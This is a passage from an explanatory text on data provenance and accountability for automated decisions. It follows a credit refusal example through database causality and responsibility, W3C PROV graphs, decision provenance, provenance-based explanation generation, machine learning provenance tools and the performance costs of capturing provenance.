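If the lender deletes c1, the flag stays because of c2 and m3, and deleting c2 then removes it. Deleting one other record first is not enough to make the flag depend on m1. Either c1 and m2 or c2 and m3 can keep the flag, and a single deletion leaves at least one of these pairs intact.

Meliou and colleagues tested the ranking on the film database IMDB, with a query for all genres of films by directors named Burton. They had Tim Burton's gothic films in mind, so the genre "Musical" surprised them. The film *Sweeney Todd* and three directors, Tim, David and Humphrey Burton, rank highest, with 1/3 each. David and Humphrey share Tim's surname, which shows that the query was ambiguous. *Manon Lescaut*, an individual musical by Humphrey Burton, gets 1/5.

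Ana's namesake does not stand out in the same way, since c1 and c2 tie. Responsibility measures how much a record contributes, whether or not the record is correct. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) treats the search for causes as fault diagnosis, which has the same limit. It assumes that a normal database would not return the answer and looks for the abnormal records, but Ana did pay late once, so her flag is correct.

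Causes are easy to compute for queries that only join tables and select rows. One sets every given record to "true" in the polynomial and drops each term that contains all of another term. The records that remain are the causes. Responsibility can be harder to compute. If one can order the tables so that those sharing any given column are consecutive, as with applications, accounts and reports, the witnesses form routes through a network. A minimum cut of that network, which standard algorithms find quickly, then gives the smallest contingency set. If three tables connect in a ring, computing responsibility is NP-hard. Bertossi and Salimi proved in *Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (2016) that with recursion, as in a chain of guarantors, even deciding whether a record is a cause is NP-complete.

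### Sufficient sets and classifiers

Responsibility measures how necessary a record is to an answer. *Sufficient Explanations in Databases and their Connections to Database Repairs* (Bertossi and Pardal, 2025) introduced a matching score for sufficiency. A set of possible causes is sufficient if it produces the answer together with the given records. A record's sufficiency-degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it. Its necessity-degree is defined the same way, using necessary sets, which are sets whose deletion removes the answer. The necessity-degree equals responsibility because a record and its smallest contingency set together form a necessary set.

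The minimal sufficient sets for Ana's flag are the three witnesses. The minimal necessary sets are {c1, c2}, {c1, m3}, {c2, m1, m2} and {m1, m2, m3}. Bertossi and Pardal proved that the minimal necessary sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a record with every sufficient set. The same is true with "necessary" and "sufficient" swapped, so each list determines the other. It follows that the same records appear in both lists, and these are the relevant records.

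The two scores can still rank records differently. In one of their examples, the query checks whether a path leads from a to b, and three separate routes have one, two and three links. Breaking the connection takes three deletions, one on each route, so every link has a responsibility of 1/3, even the direct one. The sufficiency-degrees are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which fits the intuition that the direct link matters most. In another example, two routes share their last link and the first links are taken as given. The sufficiency-degree is 1/2 for every remaining link, while responsibility is 1 for the shared link and 1/2 for the others.

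Sufficient sets also connect databases with learned classifiers. An abductive explanation of a classifier's output is a minimal set of input values that fixes the output, whatever the other inputs are. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call an input necessary if it is in all of these sets, relevant if it is in at least one, and irrelevant if it is in none. Bertossi and Pardal treat the query as the classifier and each record as an input that is either present or absent. If adding records never removes the answer, a set of records that produces the answer when all other possible causes are absent also produces it when any of them are present, so the minimal sufficient sets are the abductive explanations. However, Bertossi and Pardal call a record necessary if it is in at least one minimal necessary set, and Huang and colleagues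 would call such a record relevant.

Ana's whole refusal fits this scheme. Another account or late payment can only lower her score in the lender's model, so adding records never undoes the refusal. Each minimal sufficient set consists of both accounts and two of the three reports. Deleting either account or any two reports is enough to undo the refusal.

| Record | Flag: responsibility | Flag: sufficiency-degree | Refusal: responsibility | Refusal: sufficiency-degree |
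|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| c2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| m3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| m1 and m2, each | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Both c2 and c1, Ana's own account, were necessary for the refusal. The rule would not have refused her if either record had been deleted, even though c1 was correct and only c2 was wrong.

### Results with more than one cause

Suppose Alice and Bob each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would have broken it. Neither throw is a counterfactual cause, although most people would say that both broke the bottle. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2009), in *WHY SO? or WHY NO?*, use this standard case to show why the definition needs contingencies. When contingencies are allowed, each throw is a cause with a responsibility of 1/2.

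The drawback is that copies lower each other's responsibility. Without the duplicate m2, the responsibility of m1 would be 1/2 instead of 1/3. If ten bureaus had reported the same late payment, each report's responsibility would be 1/11, although the evidence against Ana would be no weaker.

Dependency provenance has a different gap, since it can omit an input that would have been enough to produce the same decision. Suppose the lender's rule refuses anyone with a debt over 10 and, if the debt is 10 or less, anyone with more than two missed payments. Ana has a debt of 13 and three missed payments, so she meets both conditions, but the program stops after the first. Dynamic tracking marks only the debt, which is dependency-correct because changing the missed payments alone would not change the decision. An auditor would discover the second ground for refusal only after correcting the debt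 and running the rule again.

Order matters in the bottle story too, because Bob's rock breaks nothing if Alice's arrives first. Halpern and Pearl's definition can express this if the model includes a step for "Bob's rock hits an unbroken bottle". The database definition of 2010 cannot, because it depends only on which answers the query returns for which records. Its results therefore stay the same when a programmer replaces the query with an equivalent one, but it also gives m1 and m2 the same responsibility whichever of them the software read first.

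### Records that block a result

If an open dispute d exempts Ana from the flag, she has no flag because a record is present. The 2010 definitions do not cover this case, because they attribute a missing answer to absent records that would produce it, and adding records cannot bring back a flag that d has removed. They do cover an applicant who has an account but no late payment. The missing late-payment report is then a counterfactual cause of the missing flag. If the account is missing as well, each of the two missing records has a responsibility of 1/2.

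The more general definition in the 2009 paper by Meliou and colleagues lets inputs switch from true to false or back. Switching d to false restores the flag, so d is a counterfactual cause of the flag's absence. Dynamic tracking marks d along with everyone else's disputes, and it has to put the colours on the result table as a whole because there is no flag to attach them to.

An investigator can explain Ana's missing approval by asking why the lender refused her, which leads directly to c1 and c2. The PUG system reverses questions about missing answers in the same way.

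### Inputs that are used but cannot matter

If the auditor has checked m2 with the bureau and takes it as given, the polynomial becomes c1·m1 + c1 + c2·m3. The term c1·m1 is redundant because c1 alone is enough. The query still reads m1, and m1 is still in the lineage, but its responsibility is 0. A record can therefore stop being a cause when the investigator decides to trust another one.

A classifier can also have irrelevant inputs. In one example by Huang and colleagues, a classifier has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if at least two of the first three are 1. When all four are 1, the abductive explanations are the three possible pairs of the first three inputs. The fourth input is in none of these pairs, so it is irrelevant, but a log of the classifier's inputs would still list it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that an irrelevant input is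 also missing from every contrastive explanation, a minimal set of inputs whose change could alter the output.

A definition of cause can include an input that makes no difference to the outcome. In a game that the 2009 paper takes from the philosophical literature, a third player gets an electric shock if two others set their switches to the same position. The first player moves and the second copies the move, so the third is shocked whatever the first player does. Halpern and Pearl's definition still counts the first move as a cause, because it allows the second switch to be held in place while the first is moved. Meliou and colleagues avoid this by allowing only the original inputs as causes and contingencies, which excludes the second player's copied move.

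## Workflow lineage and the explanations built from it

Ana's refusal also depended on steps other than queries. The lender's software imported reports from the bureaus, matched accounts to people, ran the model and applied the rule, which somebody at the lender had approved. Database provenance takes the tables as given, so it doesn't show how c2 came to be under Ana's name before the flag query ran. Workflow provenance also covers these other steps and links them all in a graph. Engineers can record it for any software or human action because they can log a step's inputs and outputs without knowing how the step works.

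### The W3C model

The standard format for these graphs is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium, the body behind many of the web's technical standards. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three kinds of node:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table row, a car or an idea.
- An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. Running a query is an activity, and so is driving a car.
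- An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. Agents can be people, organisations or running software.

The "fixed aspects" make it possible to represent change. W3C treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities, and the drive as an activity that used one and generated the other. Likewise, if the lender removes c2 from Ana's file, the corrected file is a new entity and the refusal stays linked to the old one.

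These are the relations that matter most for a decision:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used | An activity began to make use of an entity |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing a new entity |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity came about by transforming, updating or building on an earlier one |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity, possibly following a plan |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears some responsibility for an entity |
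| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent acted for another agent, who keeps some of the responsibility |

The names are in the past tense because they describe only what has happened. A plan, meaning the steps an agent intended to follow, is an entity, so it can have versions and its own history.

### Ana's refusal as a graph

The records, totals, score and refusal are all entities. So is the model, which the lender calls version 7. Six activities lead to the refusal:

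| Activity | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Import | The bureaus' messages | m1, m2, m3 |
| Matching | a, the lender's list of accounts | c1, c2 |
| Flag query | a, c1, c2, m1, m2, m3 | The flag |
| Totals | c1, c2, m1, m2, m3 | Debt 13, missed payments 3 |
| Scoring | Income 30, debt 13, missed payments 3, model version 7 | Score 0.50 |
| Decision | The flag, score 0.50 | The refusal |

The graph also includes agents. A wasAttributedTo edge links m1 to one bureau and m2 to the other. A wasAssociatedWith edge links the decision activity to the lender's decision software, with the rule and its threshold of 0.6 as the plan. actedOnBehalfOf edges link the software to the credit officer who approved the rule, and the officer to the lender. Under PROV's rules, the officer therefore counts as associated with Ana's refusal, although no employee saw her application. In W3C's example, a student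 acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the standard doesn't specify to what degree.

Version 7 itself wasGeneratedBy a training run that used the records of past loans. The version number alone records little about the model, though. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026), on an AI-assisted tool for workplace learning, notes that a model label and a policy identifier help but are not enough to reconstruct a past response exactly. Ana's lender can store the four numbers themselves in the entity. A lender with a larger model would have to keep the model file and probably the software that ran it.

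An investigator can now trace the refusal back to the score, then to the debt of 13, then to c2, and then to the matching step, where the error happened. The provenance polynomial does not cover that step, but the graph identifies the program and the particular run to examine.

### What an edge means

An edge labelled "used" means that a step took an input, whether or not the input affected the result. W3C's example is a painter who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but one would not normally say that the painting derives from that paint. A wasDerivedFrom edge therefore also requires some influence, but the standard does not specify how much, so the person or program that writes the graph decides. Dependency provenance has an exact test for this, which PROV lacks.

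The scoring step in Ana's graph has four "used" edges, to her income, her debt, her missed payments and the model. These edges don't show which inputs raised the score, which lowered it, or by how much. The edges from the flag query are equally coarse. They give only the flag's lineage, not the three combinations, unless the lender also stores record-level provenance for that step.

The last item in a chain of derivations does not necessarily derive from the first, either. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) lists the conclusions that software may draw from a PROV graph, and none of them makes wasDerivedFrom transitive. Suppose the lender updates Ana's file when m2 arrives, and a mailing list later copies her address from the file. The new file derives from m2 and the mailing list derives from the file, but the address did not come from m2, so m2 had no effect on the mailing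 list.

The same document defines a valid graph as one that describes a consistent history. A checker would reject a graph in which the decision used the score before the model had generated it, but it would accept an invented score with plausible times. In W3C's formal semantics for PROV, valid graphs correspond to sets of statements that could all be true together, but validity does not establish that they are true. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026), on auditing knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), likewise notes that PROV does not establish that source records are true.

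Two organisations may also disagree about what happened. According to the documentation of prov, a Python library for PROV, conflicting statements about the same thing can both be valid. W3C provides for this with bundles, which are named sets of statements. Each bundle is itself an entity, so one can record who made the statements and when. The lender's account of the refusal could be one bundle, and each bureau's account of its report could be another.

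PROV's alternateOf relation, which links two entities that present the same thing, could record that m1 and m2 report the same late payment. But somebody has to notice the duplicate before adding the edge.

### Following data across organisations

CK, the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case, dealt with a phone operator that relied on another company's assessment. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) argues that discussions of accountability pay too little attention to such arrangements. According to the paper, most technical research looks at the model that makes the decision, yet many decisions come from chains of systems run by different organisations, and people usually lose sight of data once it passes from one to the next. Accountability means working out who is responsible for an outcome and who owes an explanation for it, so one first has to know who was involved.

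Decision provenance is their term for using provenance methods to expose "decision pipelines". A pipeline includes the inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its later effects, both during a system's design and while it runs. In one of their examples, sensor data feeds a predictive model, which writes to a datastore. Another process queries the datastore and passes the result to a second model, which triggers an action. Each component might belong to a different company, and a single faulty sensor could cause problems far away.

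For Ana, tracing forward would matter as much as tracing backward. If the lender reported the refusal to a bureau, or used the same wrong match to set a card limit, a correction would have to reach those places too. Singh and colleagues also want software to act on provenance while it runs, for example by stopping a model from scoring data that comes from a different kind of source than its training data.

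The paper is a proposal without an implementation, and the researchers identify most of the difficulties themselves. One is capturing the data. In what they call disclosed provenance, an application logs only what its developers programmed it to log. Observed provenance comes from the surrounding platform, such as an operating system that logs every data flow. It misses less, but the volume can be enormous, and it can't capture what an employee was thinking. The records can also be sensitive, and holding them may create legal duties. The researchers also worry about trust, because organisations have competing interests and a record that shows who was responsible may have serious consequences for the company that keeps it. They suggest standards, secure logging and independent attestation, and leave the details to future research.

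Ana's case suggests another objection, that a record of the flows between organisations can miss errors made inside one of them. Such a record would reveal the duplicate, since m1 and m2 came from different bureaus. But the bureau that sent m3 may have been right about the namesake's late payment, and the wrong match happened inside the lender. The definition of decision provenance is broad enough to include such internal steps, and *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) lists system configurations, business processes and workflow state among the things to record. But the more of this a company records, the worse the problems of volume and confidentiality become, and none of it would show how the model weighed the debt. Singh and colleagues see their approach as a complement to research on models, because it helps an auditor find the component that needs a closer look.

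### Explanations generated from the graph

Ana could not do much with a PROV graph. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) describes how to turn one into sentences that she could read. The name echoes "privacy by design", and the idea is that engineers build explanations into a system before it makes its first decision. Domain experts such as lawyers first work out which explanations the company needs, engineers then implement them, and finally the people concerned with the system check the results. The paper covers the engineers' part, which starts from the experts' requirements:

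1. **Requirements.** Each one specifies the reason for an explanation, its audience, its minimum content and a sample text. One example, based on the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions, requires the main data points. Its sample text tells the applicant that an automated system considered the information in the application and a score from a credit reference agency.
2. **Templates.** The engineers look for the data that the sample texts need and write provenance templates, which are small PROV graphs with placeholders. One template links an unspecified electoral-register record to an unspecified data provider. The application logs only the values for the placeholders. When somebody wants an explanation, the software fills in the templates and assembles the full graph.
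3. **Queries.** For each explanation, an engineer writes a query that starts at the decision and finds the data in the graph. One query returns every credit record from which the decision derives, through any number of steps. Common graph query languages did not suit PROV well enough, so the team extended a relational query engine.
4. **Sentence plans.** A plan is a syntax tree with gaps for the query results, which a language generator turns into a grammatical sentence. A dictionary adapts the wording to the reader, so that an applicant reads "your credit score" and the bank's staff read "their credit score".

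The query in step 3 treats wasDerivedFrom edges as transitive, although the standard does not define them that way, so the engineers have to make sure their templates contain no chain like the one from m2 to the mailing list.

Huynh and colleagues decided against using generative AI to word the explanations because it can produce false statements, and an explanation that a company owes by law must not mislead. Their sentence plans instead combine fixed wording from an expert with details from the log.

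The team tried the method on two scenarios. In one, a bank rejects a credit card application after consulting a credit reference agency. In the other, a local education authority allocates school places, and parents who did not get their first choice want to know why. A credit reference agency and an education authority helped design the scenarios but could not share real personal data, so the team simulated both decision systems with fictitious data.

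| | Credit card | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation requirements | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Provenance templates | 11 | 7 |
| Queries | 11 | 4 |
| Sentence plans | 22 | 11 |
| Development time in person-days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Hours per sentence | 6.5 | 2 |

The credit card figure includes part of the time the team spent building the explanation software. The school case came afterwards and reused that software. For the two reader profiles, the engineers mostly had to change "borrower" to "guardian" and "the bank" to "the school".

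Huynh and colleagues call two hours per sentence an upper bound because the engineers had no graphical tools. The team estimated the hours from the first and last entries in the version history and each engineer's share of working time. The figure may well be too low for another company, because the three engineers were co-authors and knew the method well. It also excludes the lawyers' analysis, the connection to a live decision system and the validation of the finished texts.

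The engineers had to revise earlier work 13 times. Sometimes a sentence in an explanation needed data that the query did not return, and in some of these cases the templates had not captured the data at all. In a live system, data missed this way could be permanently lost for every decision made before the fix. The team also showed the explanations to eight people from the agency and four from a school admissions team, who were overwhelmingly positive about their usefulness. All twelve represented the kind of organisation that would send such explanations, not the people who would receive them.

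### What the sentences tell Ana about her score

One of the credit card sentences begins "Your credit score was impacted by" and then lists records, such as a salary and a late payment, each with its number. Ana's version would list her income, both accounts and all three reports, so she could see an account that isn't hers and object to it.

But the word "impacted" overstates what the query shows. The query selects records by their type and derivation edges, and engineers set those edges in the templates before anyone applied. The sentence would therefore list a kind of record even if the model gave it no weight. It would also list Ana's income next to her late payments without mentioning that the income raised her score. "We took these records into account" would be accurate. The score also comes from an outside agency, so the bank's own log can show only that it arrived, unless the agency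 supplies provenance too.

Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain the inner workings of a model, and they suggest two additions. One is to store the results of post hoc explanation methods in the graph, so that queries can select the most influential inputs. The graph would then reliably record what such a method returned, which may differ from what the model did. The other is to run the decision system on altered data, record the provenance of those runs and compare it with the original. For Ana, this would mean replaying the decision without c2 and m3, and the letter could then state that the lender would not have refused her without them.

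### PROV for machine learning

Training runs usually leave a record, but most machine learning frameworks keep it in proprietary formats, according to *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025). Converters such as MLflow2PROV can help by combining records from the experiment tracker MLflow with the history of the code into a PROV graph. *yProv4ML* (2025) presents a Python library that writes PROV directly during a run. Its developers leave the contribution of each training sample to future work, so an investigator could trace the −0.3 in Ana's model to a dataset but not to particular loans.

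In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) used yProv4ML to test whether such records are enough to understand a model. They stored the training and test data, the preparation steps and the resulting formula for a simple linear regression, then repeated the steps in Excel and got the same formula. Ana's lender could check its four numbers in a similar way if it still had the old loans.

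Vonderhaar and colleagues could not reproduce the second model, which classified people as having a high or low income, in this way. Instead, they stored counterfactual explanations, which are changes to the inputs that would lead to a different output. These are post hoc explanations kept in a provenance file, though the researchers count them as a success for provenance. The library also had no proper place for preparation steps, so they had to record them as model parameters, which they call incorrect. A later reader of that graph could easily mistake a data-cleaning step for something the model had learned.

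Other projects include people in the record. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes AIPassport, a system for clinical AI that links datasets, processing steps and models. Auditors can query it to find where data came from and whether the records contain a human approval. For Ana's lender, such a record would cover the officer's approval of the rule and of each new model version.

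Software can check whether a provenance graph is complete. Sharma and Kunkel (2026), in *Ontological Knowledge Blocks*, translate legal and ethical duties into rules about what the graph of each AI decision must contain. People decide what a duty requires, and a program turns their specification into a test. Their prototype is for a system that distributes computing time among research groups. Five of its ten rules cover accountability, such as whether the graph leads back to the model, and the other five cover explanations and fairness. When they deleted the link to the model from a test graph, the accountability rules detected the gap but the fairness rules did not. Checking all ten rules typically took about 60 milliseconds per decision.

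Sharma and Kunkel wrote the test cases by hand, and they say the approach still needs testing in areas including credit scoring. Their rules would detect a lender's failure to record its model version. Ana's graph, with every link in place and c2 among the inputs, would pass the accountability rules.

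## Granularity and cost

Granularity is the size of the units that provenance links. Coarse provenance links whole files or tables to the steps that read and wrote them, while fine provenance links individual records or cells. For Ana's debt of 13, an investigator would find the following at each level:

| Unit | Recorded link | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Table | The totals step read the accounts table | Which step ran, and on which version of the table |
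| Record | The debt comes from c1 and c2 | There is a second account in the total, and somebody should check whose it is |
| Cell | The debt comes from the balance cells of c1 and c2, which the query chose by their owner cells | The owner cell of c2 is the one to check |

Finer links let people answer more questions, but there are many more of them. Suppose the lender has 100,000 applicants with two accounts each, and a single query computes everyone's debt. This query needs one link at the level of tables and 200,000 at the level of records. Dependency provenance needs far more, because every debt depends on the whole owner column. The links from 100,000 debts to 200,000 owner cells come to 20 billion if they are written out one by one. A system would then have to capture, store and search them all.

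Granularity depends on how much detail provenance gives about the steps as well as on the size of the data units. *From why-provenance to why+provenance* (Missier and Torlone, 2024) adds a scale for the steps, which runs from the general kind of operation ("this step removed rows") to its internal logic. Provenance can be fine on one scale and coarse on the other. The paper's example is ActiveClean, a program that picks faulty training records for a person to correct, retrains the model and repeats. Item-level provenance gives each record's value before and after the correction, but not why the program picked that record. Missier and Torlone argue that nobody can capture this reason by watching the program from outside, so the program itself would have to supply it.

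### Opening the steps of a workflow

Workflow systems usually assume that every output of a step depends on all of that step's inputs. *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues, 2012) replaced this assumption with links between individual input and output records for steps whose code the system can read.

Their running example is a car sale. A buyer asks for a model, and four dealers each check how many cars of that model they have, how many they sold recently and whether this buyer has asked before. Each dealer then bids a price. Another step picks the lowest bid, the buyer accepts or declines, and the winning dealer updates its records. A coarse log would contain the request, the four bids and the buyer's choice, but it would not show whether a Honda Civic on the lot affected the sale of a VW Jetta.

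The dealers' steps, which the paper calls modules, have a memory, or state. Formally, a module consists of a name, table layouts for its input, state and output, and two queries:

Q_state: input × state → new state

Q_out: input × state → output

State matters because an earlier run can affect a later one. The lender's matching program might have assigned c2 to Ana two years ago and stored the match. A log of the inputs to this week's run would then not show the mistake.

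Developers write the two queries in Pig Latin, a language for processing large datasets, and the Lipstick system derives the links from the queries. Some of the code may remain opaque. For instance, the dealers' pricing formula is an ordinary program function called CalcBid, so Lipstick links its output to all of its inputs.

Lipstick stores provenance as a graph, with a node for each record and each operation. Suppose dealer 1 has an Accord (C1) and two Civics (C2 and C3), and the buyer wants a Civic:

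1. The join combines the request with C2 and with C3, which gives two nodes labelled ·. C1 plays no part.
2. Grouping by model merges the two into one row, with a node labelled δ.
3. A count node adds up C2⊗1 and C3⊗1, which gives 2.
4. A node for CalcBid takes the collected information and returns a price of $20,000.

The graph also has a node for every run of a module. Each input, state and output record connects to the run through another · node, because the result depended on both.

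### Zooming and deleting

An analyst may want details for one module and only an overview of the others. The ZoomOut operation finds all nodes that lie between a module's inputs or state and its outputs, removes them together with the state, and replaces them with one node for each run. ZoomIn reverses this exactly. ZoomOut always covers all runs of a module, because they may share state. Zooming out makes the graph easier to read but doesn't save storage, because the system must keep the hidden nodes to zoom back in.

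The graph also supports "what if" questions about missing records. To find out what depends on a record, Lipstick deletes it and follows the consequences:

1. Remove the record's node and all its edges.
2. Remove every node that has lost all its incoming edges.
3. Remove every node labelled · or ⊗ that has lost even one incoming edge, because joint use requires all its parts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more nodes disappear.

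Deleting C2 also deletes its · node, but the δ node still has an edge from C3. The count drops from 2 to 1, and the bid remains. Amsterdamer and colleagues conclude that the calculation of the bid does not depend on C2, but this is true only in the sense that dealer 1 would still have made a bid. CalcBid calculated the $20,000 price from a stock of two Civics, and the price might have been different with one. One of the paper's example questions is what dealer 1 would have bid without C2, and answering it requires running CalcBid again.

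The same thing happens with Ana's refusal. Deleting c2 corrects the debt and the number of missed payments, but the node for the score still has incoming edges, so it stays in the graph with its old value of 0.50. Only a replay of the model gives the corrected score of 0.77.

### What Lipstick cost in 2011

The team tested Lipstick on simulated car sales with 20,000 cars and on weather workflows with real monthly observations from Arctic stations. In the weather workflows, each of 24 modules adds a new measurement to its station's history and computes the lowest temperature.

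| Workflow | Time per run without provenance | With provenance | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car sale, 10 bids per dealer | 2.7 s | 7 s | 159% |
| Car sale, 100 bids per dealer | 3.8 s | 11.9 s | 213% |
| Weather, all stations in parallel | – | – | 16.5% |
| Weather, groups of six in parallel | – | – | 20% |
| Weather, one station after another | – | – | 35% |

These measurements were made in 2011 on a laptop with 4 GB of memory, so the absolute times are no guide to current systems, but the differences between the workflows are more useful. In the car sales workflow, the overhead grew with every run because the dealers consult their earlier bids. In the weather workflows, the running time did not increase measurably with the number of earlier runs.

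Lipstick traced each sale to between 1.8% and 2.2% of the state records, 415 on average, and to two inputs from the buyers. Coarse provenance would link each sale to all 20,000 cars and all 10,000 inputs. Each dealer had 5,000 cars of 12 models, or about 417 per model, so Lipstick narrowed the answer down to roughly the cars of the right model at one dealer. A person who knew the workflow would have guessed the same, but the system's advantage is that it works this out without such a person.

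Reading the provenance took little time by comparison. Loading it and building the graph took less than 8 seconds, zooming out took at most about 2 seconds, and deletions mostly took less than a millisecond.

### Provenance for every cell

Developers clean and reshape data before training a model, and these changes can affect what the model learns. Chapman, Missier and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing and Querying Fine-grained Provenance of Preprocessing Pipelines in Data Science*, recorded this preparation cell by cell. They sorted common operations into types, such as removing rows, adding columns and changing values, and wrote a small PROV template for each type. When an operation runs, the software fills in the template only for the cells that change.

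They compared this with a coarse log of the steps, using twelve types of question that developers might ask. The coarse log was enough to answer four: which operations ran on the dataset, which ran on a given column, what the pipeline deleted, and which step deleted a given column. Cell-level provenance was enough to answer all twelve, including where a particular value came from and how each step changed the spread of values in a column.

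The time and storage needed for provenance depended on the operations. One-hot encoding replaces a column of categories with a separate 0-or-1 column for each category. In a pipeline for US census data, one such step replaced seven columns with 90. The table had 32,561 people, so the step created 2.9 million cells, each with its own provenance. Capturing that provenance took 386 seconds, whereas the whole pipeline ran in 8.3 seconds without it. The stored provenance took up 3.8 GB, or nearly 8 kilobytes for every cell of the original table.

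Two years later, *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (Chapman, Lauro and colleagues, 2023) presented a new version that uses a more compact format, writes the data in parallel and stores them in a graph database.

| | Credit risk | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Income (census) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,000 | 7,214 | 32,561 |
| Columns before and after | 21, 60 | 53, 8 | 15, 104 |
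| Links between cells and steps | 255,000 | 451,412 | 9.7 million |
| Pipeline alone, 2021 | 0.65 s | 5.0 s | 8.3 s |
| Capture, 2023 | 1.8 s | 1.4 s | 28 s |
| Stored provenance, 2021 | 75 MB | 199 MB | 3.8 GB |
| Stored provenance, 2023 | 20 MB | 71 MB | 1.04 GB |

The team reports a tenfold speed-up. The 2021 tests ran on a server and the 2023 tests on a laptop, so the times are not strictly comparable, but the drop in storage does not depend on the machine.

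The new version also spares developers from marking each operation in their code, because the software compares the table before and after a step and infers the type of change. The drawback is that it has to reconstruct information that was available when the operation ran. To trace a join, a first attempt searched the input tables for every output row, at about 0.07 seconds per row. At that rate, the smallest join in the team's tests, with at least 390,978 rows, would have taken more than seven hours. Lookup tables solved the speed problem, but the provenance of that join still took up 1.02 GB, more than twice the size of the two input tables.

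If a step uses a function that a developer wrote, the software can detect which records changed but not which inputs caused the change, so it assumes that all of them did. The stored provenance for this step still has a link for every cell, so it looks as detailed as the rest, but it is no more informative than a coarse log. An investigator who doesn't know this could take a link to c2 as evidence that c2 mattered.

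Developers can also pause tracking so that several operations count as one step. Unlike ZoomOut, this cannot be undone, because the software never records the individual operations.

### Capturing during the run or afterwards

A system can capture provenance while a query runs or recompute it when somebody asks. Suppose the lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and 200 applicants complain. If capture doubles the work, it adds the equivalent of 100,000 query runs. If recomputing provenance takes as much work as three normal runs, doing so only for the complaints adds the equivalent of 600.

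The saving is possible only if the lender keeps the old versions of its tables, the exact queries and often the software. It must also be able to repeat every step, which is difficult if one of them called an outside service, such as a bureau's website, that now returns something else. A sensible compromise would be to capture the bureau's reply during the run and rerun the lender's own queries later.

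Perm, an older provenance system built by modifying PostgreSQL, offers both options. According to Chapman and colleagues, it took three to four times as long as normal on most queries of TPC-H, a standard set of business queries for testing databases. Their own system writes small pieces of provenance during the run and puts them together only when somebody asks a question.

### Rewriting the query or changing the engine

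A system can capture provenance during the run either by rewriting the query so that the result includes provenance, or by changing the database engine so that it records which rows it used. Rewriting works on any database. A modified engine can reuse data structures that it builds anyway, but the system then works only with that engine.

Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, measured how long both approaches took to capture provenance and check a simple condition on it, using the DuckDB database on a laptop with about 10 GB of TPC-H data. Rewriting added between 2,000% and 75,000% to the running time of queries with many derivations. At the upper end, a query that normally takes a second would need more than twelve minutes. The rewritten query has to return an ordinary table, so it repeats each output row once for every combination of inputs that produced it and attaches the inputs' values.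 Ana's flag would need three rows instead of one, but a total over a million records would need a million.

The modified engine did better with these queries and worse with others. It returns only the positions of the rows it used, so another join has to fetch their values. For queries with few results and many contributing records, this added 300% to 700% overhead. Summers also cites earlier estimates of the slowdown that range from 20% to a factor of 10,000, so an average would be of little use for planning a system.

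Rewriting can add less overhead than this. ProvSQL, a PostgreSQL add-on, also rewrites queries, but it attaches a single identifier to each row instead of copying values. Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025), in *ProvSQL*, put its overall overhead at around two to three times the running time of the plain query, though this varies between queries. They tested it on databases of several gigabytes. ProvSQL returns an error instead of incorrect provenance when it doesn't support a query.

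### Circuits instead of expanded polynomials

ProvSQL's identifiers point into a circuit, a graph in which every sum and product is a node that other nodes can reuse. The saving can be enormous. Suppose an applicant qualifies for a fast decision if a bureau has confirmed her identity and a bureau has confirmed her address, and two bureaus have each confirmed both. If the query merges duplicates for each check before joining them, the provenance is

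(i1 + i2)·(a1 + a2) = i1·a1 + i1·a2 + i2·a1 + i2·a2.

The two sides are equal in every commutative semiring, so they give the same answers. Their sizes are very different once there are more checks:

| Checks, with two confirmations each | Nodes in the circuit | Terms after expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 39 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 79 | 1,048,576 |

Each new check adds four nodes to the circuit but doubles the number of terms. A circuit can also share parts between outputs. The product c1·m1 is part of both Ana's flag and her number of missed payments, and a circuit stores it only once.

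In ProvSQL, input records have random identifiers. The identifier of a computed row is a hash of the operation and its inputs' identifiers, so running the same query on the same data produces the same identifiers and adds nothing to the circuit. An early version kept the circuit in an ordinary database table, which caused conflicts when several queries wrote to it at once. Keeping it in shared memory limited its size and risked losing it in a crash. The current version writes to files that only grow, and the operating system keeps the most-used parts in memory.

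Sen and colleagues compared ProvSQL with GProM, another system that rewrites queries, on 29 test queries and 1 GB of data. ProvSQL captured the provenance of all 29. GProM captured it for 18, ran out of memory on three and did not support the remaining eight.

Reading a count or a security level from a circuit takes one pass from the inputs to the output. Probabilities can take far more work. ProvSQL ran out of memory computing them for three of the 29 queries, even though it had captured the provenance of those three without trouble.

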